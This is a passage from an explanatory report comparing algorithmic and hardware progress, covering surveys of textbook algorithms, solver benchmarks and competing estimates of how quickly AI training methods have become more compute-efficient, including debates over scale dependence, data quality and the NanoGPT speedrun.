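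| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one rank a year in Go | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Whole-number planning problems | Speed doubled every year | All, since hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

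The 50 to 100 per cent range is a rough summary of these results, not an average, and several of them fall outside it. Satisfiability programs look for a combination of true and false values that meets a set of logical conditions. If they take 10 per cent less time each year, their speed doubles every six and a half years, much more slowly than hardware speed did. Planning solvers improved faster than hardware.

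The data are also noisy. Over two years, the time needed to solve individual satisfiability problems fell by anywhere from almost nothing to almost 100%. For factoring, the record holders used about 10,000 times as much computing time as those in 1990, so the growth in digits reflects more computing as well as better methods. The physics examples came from a report that argued for more funding of simulations. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than examples that people choose after seeing the results, and describes the whole study as preliminary.

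A later test of satisfiability programs found that gains from algorithms and hardware were more evenly balanced. Epoch AI reports that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and early-2000s programs on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

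### A survey of 113 algorithm families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid picking only successful examples. They used the courses at 20 leading universities to identify 11 areas of computer science, then chose one widely used textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. These 57 textbooks gave them 113 families of algorithms, each made up of methods for the same problem. They traced each family's history through 1,137 research papers.

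The survey counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the growth rate of worst-case running time, which is the number of steps the algorithm needs for the hardest input of a given size. Papers report this measure most often, and it requires no assumptions about which inputs people typically have. The survey included only methods that guarantee an exact answer.

For each algorithm family, Sherry and Thompson divided the number of steps the first algorithm needs by the number the best later one needs, then converted this ratio to an average yearly rate. They compared that rate with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

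| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The results depend on problem size because many of the improvements give larger gains on larger problems. For the median algorithm family, algorithmic gains exceed hardware gains only at about a trillion items, far more than most programs handle.

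The families also varied widely around the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. Some of those with little or no improvement had already reached the theoretical optimum, while others may have received little attention or remained too slow to use.

Most of these extreme gains came from replacing an algorithm whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares such an algorithm to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with one ten-digit dial has 10 possible combinations, a lock with four dials has 10,000, and a lock with 50 has 10^50, too many for any computer to try. A method that avoids trying every combination can make the problem solvable, but the size of the speed-up means little when the original method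 could never have finished.

Algorithms also improved in rare jumps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One family finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. Its first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Later algorithms soon reduced this to n², then n log n, and in 1982 to n. No method can have a better growth rate, because any method must read all n numbers. For a million numbers, the total gain is a trillionfold. All of it came in the first five years, although averaged over the 40 years to 2017 it equals a doubling every year.

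Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 65 per cent of the algorithm families to check whether better growth rates usually came with many extra steps, as they do in some fast matrix multiplication. The improvements were almost the same with these fuller counts. They still measured steps rather than seconds, so the check doesn't cover delays such as fetching data from memory.

The survey also misses improvements that leave the growth rate unchanged. Bixby's planning model ran 43,500 times as fast in 2003, but the solver still used Dantzig's simplex method, so the survey would count no improvement. Its results are therefore a better guide to how often researchers find fundamentally better methods than to how much faster software has become.

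### Typical gains and selected ones

Converting the main results to yearly rates shows how much the choice of problem matters.

| Evidence | Algorithms | Hardware | How the problems were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model, 1988 to 2003 | 104% | 58% | One model, probably for its large gain |
| Bixby's linear programs, 1988 to 2004 | 66% | 59% | A solver developer's test set |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs | 12% | 16% | Mostly public benchmarks |
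| Koch and colleagues, whole-number problems | 22% | 16% | Public benchmarks |
| Sherry and Thompson, median for 1 million items | 15% | Over 28% | Textbooks |

For textbook problems of moderate size, algorithms have typically improved more slowly than hardware, and often hardly at all. Faster chips speed up nearly every program, but a better algorithm helps only with the problems it can solve. Algorithmic gains have matched or exceeded hardware gains over long periods mainly where many people kept working on a valuable problem that had several parts to improve, as with solvers. AI training also attracts sustained commercial effort, so solvers are probably a better guide to its progress than the median family of textbook problems.

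## How fast have AI training methods become more efficient?

Each year, developers need several times less compute to train a language model to a given standard. Most of the recent estimates put the efficiency gain at between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, far above the 22 per cent a year that Koch and colleagues found for solvers of whole-number problems. The estimates for language models are also much less certain. Koch and colleagues could run old and new solvers on the same computer, but training a leading language model costs millions of dollars, so researchers mostly compare models that companies have already released. Many of those companies don't publish how much compute they used.

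"Methods" here includes the choice of training data. In small experiments reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that better data saved more compute than changes to the models themselves.

### Holding the result fixed

The simplest way to estimate the rate of progress is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Suppose a model from January 2023 reached a certain test score with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and one from January 2025 reached the same score with 10^23. The compute used fell by a factor of 8 in two years, which is three halvings, or one every 8 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, per year.

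Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, developers could train a program to the same accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, halving roughly every 15 months.

The method needs few assumptions, but it often relies on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, a rival model released about a month earlier, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Researchers therefore fit lines through more models and compare the results for many levels of performance.

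### Separating compute from time

Another approach is to fit an equation that relates capability to both compute and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b.

C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods.

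Compute and methods have both improved over time, so their effects are hard to tell apart. To isolate compute, Ho and colleagues compared larger and smaller Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way. Across three families of these models, k averaged 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 to the score.

Once they had k, they could subtract the effect of compute from the scores of leading models. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, developers would need to raise log F by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. Because this is a natural logarithm, that means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. By this estimate, training methods became about 6 times as efficient each year.

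The estimated gain is very sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20× a year. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Across the three model families, the plausible range is from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50× a year.

Anson Ho also led the earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated the 8-month halving time by fitting a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023. The estimate's interval of about 2 to 22 months is wider than in the original version because it reflects updated data.

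In 2026, Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is higher than either paper's main estimate, partly because Ho tried to account for all stages of training. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", but thinks it unlikely that several methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

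### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the highest estimates measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an existing model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods that helps developers build models more capable than any before.

Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line for each level. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60-fold. For the following year, Scher expected a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

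Catching up can be faster because developers can learn from a model that already exists. One technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an example from Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a model called BERT but took only about 3 per cent as much compute to train. This cuts the compute needed for a model about as good as BERT by a factor of more than 30, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The saving doesn't help developers build a model much better than BERT.

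Estimates of the rate of progress can depend more on what is measured than on which data are used. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to study 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its data give three very different rates of progress.

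| What the comparison covers | Total fall in compute | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that developers share | 7.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Smallest model from a major developer to reach a fixed score | 50 times | 6 times |
| Smallest model from any developer to reach that score | about 8,000 times | 60 times |

The yearly rates assume about 1.6 years between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods, and about 2.2 years for the smallest models. The last row closely matches Scher's highest figure, and the first row is close to the 2.8 times a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

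The rates for the smallest models are high partly because a record low comes from an unusually efficient model. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for release dates and differences between companies, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The fixed score was also low, and a model had already passed it by January 2023.

A company can measure frontier progress more directly, because it knows how its own older methods perform at different scales. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

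If the company tries the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, it might find that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The two answers differ because some advances help more in larger training runs. Davidson guesses that rumours of companies improving efficiency tenfold a year come from the first calculation.

### What the estimates miss

Secrecy about compute affects every outside estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* then halved an earlier estimate of the computing power behind one group of Claude models.

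If researchers overestimate the compute used to train a new model, they underestimate how efficient its training was. Suppose they estimate that efficiency rose 6-fold a year for two years, or 36-fold in total. If the newest models used only a third of the compute the researchers assumed, the true gain is 108-fold, or about 10-fold a year.

Researchers with access to a company's records can't always publish what they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

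Developers also differ in how good their methods are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction. Suppose one company has ten times as much compute as another and its methods are twice as efficient. If their methods are assumed to be equal, the company's whole advantage will appear to come from compute. The result will overstate the effect of extra compute and understate how much of the improvement over time came from better methods. If the company with less compute has the better methods, the bias runs the other way.

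In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating and that true growth could be up to nine times slower. If that slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain each year would become a gain of about 13 per cent, not far above the lowest estimate that Tadepalli combined.

Mertens and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. But they assume each developer's advantage stays fixed throughout the period. If a company's private methods improved while its compute grew, they could still attribute some of the gain to compute.

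Most estimates also miss much of the training that follows pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often use reinforcement learning in this later training, rewarding a model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures that Kaplan published for three versions of Claude Sonnet. All three predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

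In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that period therefore came from training done after pretraining.

An estimate that covers only pretraining leaves out these gains. An estimate based on the finished model's test scores includes them but may leave out the compute that later training used. If pretraining and later training each take 10^25 FLOP and researchers count only pretraining, the model looks twice as efficient as it is.

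### Did compute or better methods drive recent progress?

Researchers often use a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods since a stated date. A company that uses 5 times as much physical compute as before, with methods that are 6 times as efficient, has 30 times as much effective compute.

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' equation, compute and methods each contribute in proportion to the logarithm of their growth factor. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for leading language models grows by a factor of 5 each year.

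| Yearly gain from better methods | Share of progress from methods | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 70% |
| 3 times | 41% | 59% |
| 6 times | 53% | 47% |
| 10 times | 59% | 41% |
| 50 times | 71% | 29% |

Better methods contributed more than added compute if they improved efficiency by more than fivefold a year, but the evidence isn't precise enough to show whether they did. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies a nearly even split. The scores of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised them by about 0.3.

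Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold at the frontier in their data. Kaplan, by contrast, concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

The two disagree less about the pace of better methods than these conclusions suggest. Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is rapid for a period of less than two years. It looks small only beside the 5,000-fold increase in compute, which is unusually large. If compute had grown 5 times a year, it would have increased only about 50-fold over the study's whole period. With the same gain from methods, compute's share of the credit in the calculation behind the table would then be about 66 per cent instead of 81 per cent.

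The choice of models helps explain the 5,000-fold figure. The study's best early model was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used far less compute than GPT-4, released by OpenAI a few months earlier. Its best late model was GPT-4.5, whose strength came mainly from a very large pretraining run. The study's data end only weeks before OpenAI released o3. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining, but Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149. A comparison that ended with o3 would probably have attributed more of the improvement to training after pretraining.

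Kaplan's main evidence is that some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, that limit includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of later training. But the limit applies to "most" of the year's models, and a commenter noted that the largest ones may have used more. Anthropic hasn't published the compute for each model, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its progress came from better methods. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods.

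Kaplan's claim is plausible for Anthropic's recent models, especially if efficiency is improving by close to 10 times a year. Across the industry, the evidence suggests that compute and better methods have both contributed a lot, and it doesn't support the 80 to 90 per cent figure as a general rule.

### Compared with hardware

Almost all the estimates show training methods improving faster than AI chips.

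| Measure | Gain per year | Time to halve compute or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 15 months |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Shared methods in language models, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Leading language models, 2025 estimate | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 months |
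| Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

At 6 times a year, training methods improve as much in one year as chips do in about four and a half. Even the bottom of Ho's 80 per cent interval, 2 times a year, is faster than the 1.49 times for chips and the 1.55 times of Koomey's law before 2009. But the slowest rate that Whitfill's objection allows, about 13 per cent a year, would be much slower than the rate for chips.

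The gains from chips and methods multiply. If in one year chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold and training efficiency grows sixfold, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about ninefold.

Koomey's record covers 63 years, though, while most of the evidence for the fastest AI rates covers three years or less. The AI evidence also gives little reason to think that progress has been steady. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' capability scores rose by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But when they ran similar tests on simulated data with no acceleration, they wrongly detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

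OpenAI's pretraining data show a sharper change. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text, measured by log-perplexity (lower is better). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It doesn't say how much compute each model used, so we can't tell from the data how much of the acceleration came from better methods.

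## Do separate advances in AI training multiply together?

Most estimates of training efficiency compare finished models, so they give a total without showing which advances produced it. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that total by testing individual advances in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The advances they could measure or estimate together accounted for less than a 100-fold reduction at small scale.

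The largest single change in those years was the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer can use any earlier word directly. Nearly all leading language models are now Transformers.

### Testing advances separately and together

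Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

| What the component does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87 |
| Adjusts the model after each batch of text | 1.67 |
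| Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 |
| Transforms values inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Changes the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

They then put older versions of four components, all except the second in the table, into one model, the "Retro" Transformer. If the separate gains multiplied together, the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

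Both comparisons fall short by a factor of about 2.7, which suggests that nearly all the overlap is among the four smaller changes. That inference is uncertain because the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9. By either method, the combined gain is smaller than the product.

### Why the product can be too high

The gains from two advances can fail to multiply because the advances fix the same problem or each depends on the other. The table shows the compute needed for a task with neither advance, with one, and with both. It also shows the compute researchers would predict if they measured each advance separately and multiplied the results.

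| | Neither | Only one | Both | Predicted by adding each to the old method | Predicted by removing each from the new method | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 50 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fix the same problem | 100 | 50 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Depend on each other | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a modern model and found that the product of the components' separate effects was higher than their combined effect. This suggests that modern components work especially well with one another. If they had mainly fixed the same problems, removing any one of them would have done little harm, and the product would have been too low.

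The paper offers a similar explanation, comparing the experiment to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing every old part this way would exaggerate how much each new part had improved the car.

This is a problem for anyone who multiplies gains from separate papers to estimate total progress. Successive advances can still multiply if developers measure each one on top of the best existing method, but the later gains may be smaller than the original papers reported.

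### Advances that help more at larger scale

The small experiments leave most of the 22,000-fold total unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues think much of the rest comes from scale-dependent advances, whose multipliers grow with the amount of compute. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and fitted the equation

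loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

Because of this difference, each time a Transformer's compute increases 10-fold, an LSTM's compute must increase about 25-fold to match it. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time. In the paper's own comparison, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easier target and 29-fold at a harder one.

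The Retro Transformer's α was 0.089, close to the modern value, so the four smaller changes seem to help by about the same factor at every scale tested.

The other scale-dependent advance is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule which implied that developers with 10 times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times their previous size. The two rules give similar results for small training runs, but the older one wastes more and more compute as runs get larger.

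Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's compute in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The paper suggests that better data, other omitted advances or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

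Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for small training runs, at 10^16 FLOP, all the advances together gave only about a 20-fold gain, whereas Moore's law at its 1975 rate gives 32-fold in ten years. A university group that kept training very small models may therefore have gained less from better methods than from better chips, while companies with large budgets gained far more from methods.

### One set of models, two growth rates

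Measured progress can continue after people stop inventing anything, as with sorting longer and longer lists. If developers train the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, its measured advantage over an LSTM keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, makes a Transformer about twice as efficient at any scale. If developers train such models with exponentially more compute, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

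Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much compute developers save by not using LSTMs. The second is more useful for predicting whether next year's methods will be better than this year's, because developers don't plan to go back to LSTMs.

Steven Byrnes uses this argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to question the claim that the compute needed for training halves every 8 months. On this view, much of the measured trend comes from using the Transformer at ever larger scale. A commenter replied that the data include models of different sizes from the same period, so the analysis could in principle separate the effect of new methods from that of added compute. The commenter conceded that compute and time were so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

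### Extrapolating from small experiments

Ho, whose 8-month estimate this argument challenges, accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that scale dependence probably explains a large part of measured progress. But Ho criticised an earlier version of the Gundlach paper for extrapolating its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The revised version stops at a lower level of compute, but this shortens the extrapolation by only about one order of magnitude.

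Small errors matter a great deal over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two values of α by 25 per cent. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold when they didn't. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more secure than the 3,360-fold total.

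If the small difference between the modern and Retro Transformers (0.093 versus 0.089) were real, it would nearly double the modern version's advantage over six orders of magnitude, whereas the paper treats that advantage as constant.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work with better settings found only a small difference.

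Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from balancing model size and training text by assuming that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then switched to the Chinchilla rule. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many of the models followed.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the paper tested six advances when the field had produced more than 40. One of the paper's authors replied that many of those came after the study period ended in mid-2023. The paper's results therefore can't rule out faster progress since then. Ho adds that capabilities rose in the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain.

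### Tuning and its ceiling

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Developers also do a lot of tuning, fitting a program to particular chips and a particular training setup. Byrnes guesses that tuning could make a careless first version 20 times faster, and a version that developers had already worked on for many months perhaps 3 times faster.

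But the gains from tuning are limited, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 per cent of the time and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that tuning could bring a 10-fold improvement after two years, 100-fold after four and 1,000-fold after six.

New hardware needs new tuning, which can look like endless progress. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed. It doubles the number of chips, but delays in communication between them reduce the figure to 40 per cent. Programmers then get it back to 60. The company now trains twice as fast as it did at first, entirely because it has twice as many chips. Anyone who also counts a 1.5-fold gain from better software will wrongly conclude that training is three times as fast.

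Published figures fit this account. One of Byrnes's commenters listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that reached between 30 and 55 per cent of their hardware's peak speed, with no steady rise over time.

Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflated a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, which Byrnes finds absurd. A commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and hadn't claimed that it held for seven years. Byrnes replied that even with a slower start, the gain would be at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes has no experience training language models and presents the double counting as a guess.

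### Breaking down a 600-fold fall in cost

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a model called nanochat, which cost about $73 to train (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes checks the argument against this roughly 600-fold saving by suggesting how four kinds of progress might multiply to produce it.

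| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 29% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 26% |
| Tuning | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 35% |
| All four | 600 | 149% |

The cost can fall by a factor of 2.5 a year without any of the four growing quickly. Better methods, tuning and data together give a 100-fold gain. That is 93 per cent a year, about three times the growth rate for hardware.

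The breakdown is only an illustration. Byrnes took the hardware figure from Epoch AI's estimate of 30 per cent a year and chose the other three factors to fit the total, without testing them separately. Different values could fit just as well, such as 10 for learning methods and 4 for data.

### Gains on different things

Vladimir Nesov has raised another objection to multiplying yearly gains. Suppose a farm grows 100 apples, 100 oranges and 100 pears. It increases its apples tenfold in one year, its oranges in the next and its pears in the third. Its total output rises tenfold, from 300 to 3,000, although multiplying the three yearly gains would suggest a 1,000-fold rise.

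Advances in AI training can help different sizes of model and different abilities. One advance might help small models answer factual questions, and a later one might help much larger models write code. If the first does nothing for the larger models, the two gains don't multiply. Strict filtering of training text, for example, may help only smaller models, because a large model can need more text than the filter leaves.

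One reply to Nesov is that most recognised advances carry over to larger scales. The Transformer still beats the LSTM there, and the Chinchilla rule matters more. Nesov accepts that some advances compound but thinks their combined gain is modest. The objection therefore applies most strongly to long chains of yearly estimates, in which both the models and the tests change.

### How much of the gain comes from better data?

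The fastest estimates put efficiency gains from better methods at tenfold a year. Ho points out that at this rate, the methods behind GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from data. According to Ho, Millidge notes that developers used to train models on raw web pages and now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other AI models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, so they evidently expect better data to help, but we can't infer from their spending how much it helps. Ho agrees that data matters a lot but isn't sure it accounts for most of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other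 models' output and still found very fast progress.

Patel and Han tested directly whether separate advances multiply. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the change in text accounts for about two thirds of the two gains added together.

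Patel and Han conclude that improvements to the recipe and to the text are mostly independent. They modelled each test score as the sum of a recipe effect and a text effect, which explained 88 per cent of the variation. But this is a weak test of whether the gains multiply. Suppose better text adds 10 points to a score, a better recipe adds 4, and the two together add 12 instead of 14. A simple sum would still explain about 99 per cent of the variation, even though the recipe adds only half as much when combined with better text as it does alone.

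Their own yearly rates suggest a substantial overlap. They report that efficiency rose by a factor of 1.51 a year from data, 1.24 from recipes and 1.57 from both together. Over six years, the joint rate gives about a 15-fold gain, while the separate gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes multiply to about 44. The combined gain is about a third of that product. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap, with a combined gain of 7.9 against a product of 21.7. Both experiments suggest that advances in AI training compound, but by less than their separate multipliers imply.

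The result is consistent with the claim that the Transformer was the most important advance, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they couldn't measure the gain from better data.

Data quality may also matter less for larger models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model has capacity to spare, and can do better with a larger, messier collection than with many repeats of a small, clean one. Many improvements to training recipes keep large runs from failing, which barely helps small runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite mixed evidence from larger runs. At 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most older collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of one another, though one newer collection's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

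The choice of tests matters too. One collection in the study, the Pile, includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. Models trained on it did worse than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming might have ranked the collections differently.

The experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models and public data since 2019, but doesn't establish it for leading models. It also leaves out text written by AI and by paid experts, which companies now use heavily. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so there will eventually be no more good text for better filtering to find.

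### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows more clearly how small gains accumulate. Programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, always on the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record builds on the code of the previous one.

METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together the records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or a compounded average of about 4.6 per cent per record.

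Many of the records were much smaller improvements than that. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes 25 successive changes that cut the time from 180.8 seconds to 132.2. None saved more than 3.6 per cent, and one saved only 0.2 per cent. The changes included sending data between chips more efficiently, removing a layer and upgrading a software library.

As with the matrix program, the gains in such a list multiply to give the total by construction. But the record is also evidence that programmers kept finding changes that still helped after dozens of earlier ones.

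METR also sorted the records by how original they were. Ideas that contributors took directly from existing papers or software gave a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work gave a 3.0-fold gain, and new inventions gave a 1.6-fold gain. The early records came mostly from catching up with published research, so their pace is weak evidence of how fast people discover new methods.

Progress was uneven. The table combines METR's and Brunborg's times with a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* that reports a 15-fold gain over roughly the first eight months.

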